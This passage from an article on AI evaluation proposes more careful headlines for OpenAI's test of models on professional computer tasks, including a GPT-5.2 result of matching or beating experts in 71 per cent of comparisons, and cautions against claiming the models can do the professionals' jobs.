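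### A headline the evidence supports

OpenAI's test ranked a competitor's model first in 2025, which makes it harder to argue that the company designed it to flatter its own products. The work is better than most in this field, and its main result needs only a more careful description. For September 2025, an accurate headline would have been:

**Professionals still prefer experts' work to the best AI's on 220 computer tasks**

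For GPT-5.2, the most recent model with an explicitly human-graded score, it would be:

**Experts rate GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's in 71 per cent of comparisons on clearly specified computer tasks**

The article under the headline should give the shares of wins, ties and losses, and mention that the professionals wrote the tasks themselves. It should not claim that the model can do their jobs. Reviewers can prefer a piece of work to a colleague's even when it isn't fit to send out, as Epoch AI's tests against its own standard for employees suggest.
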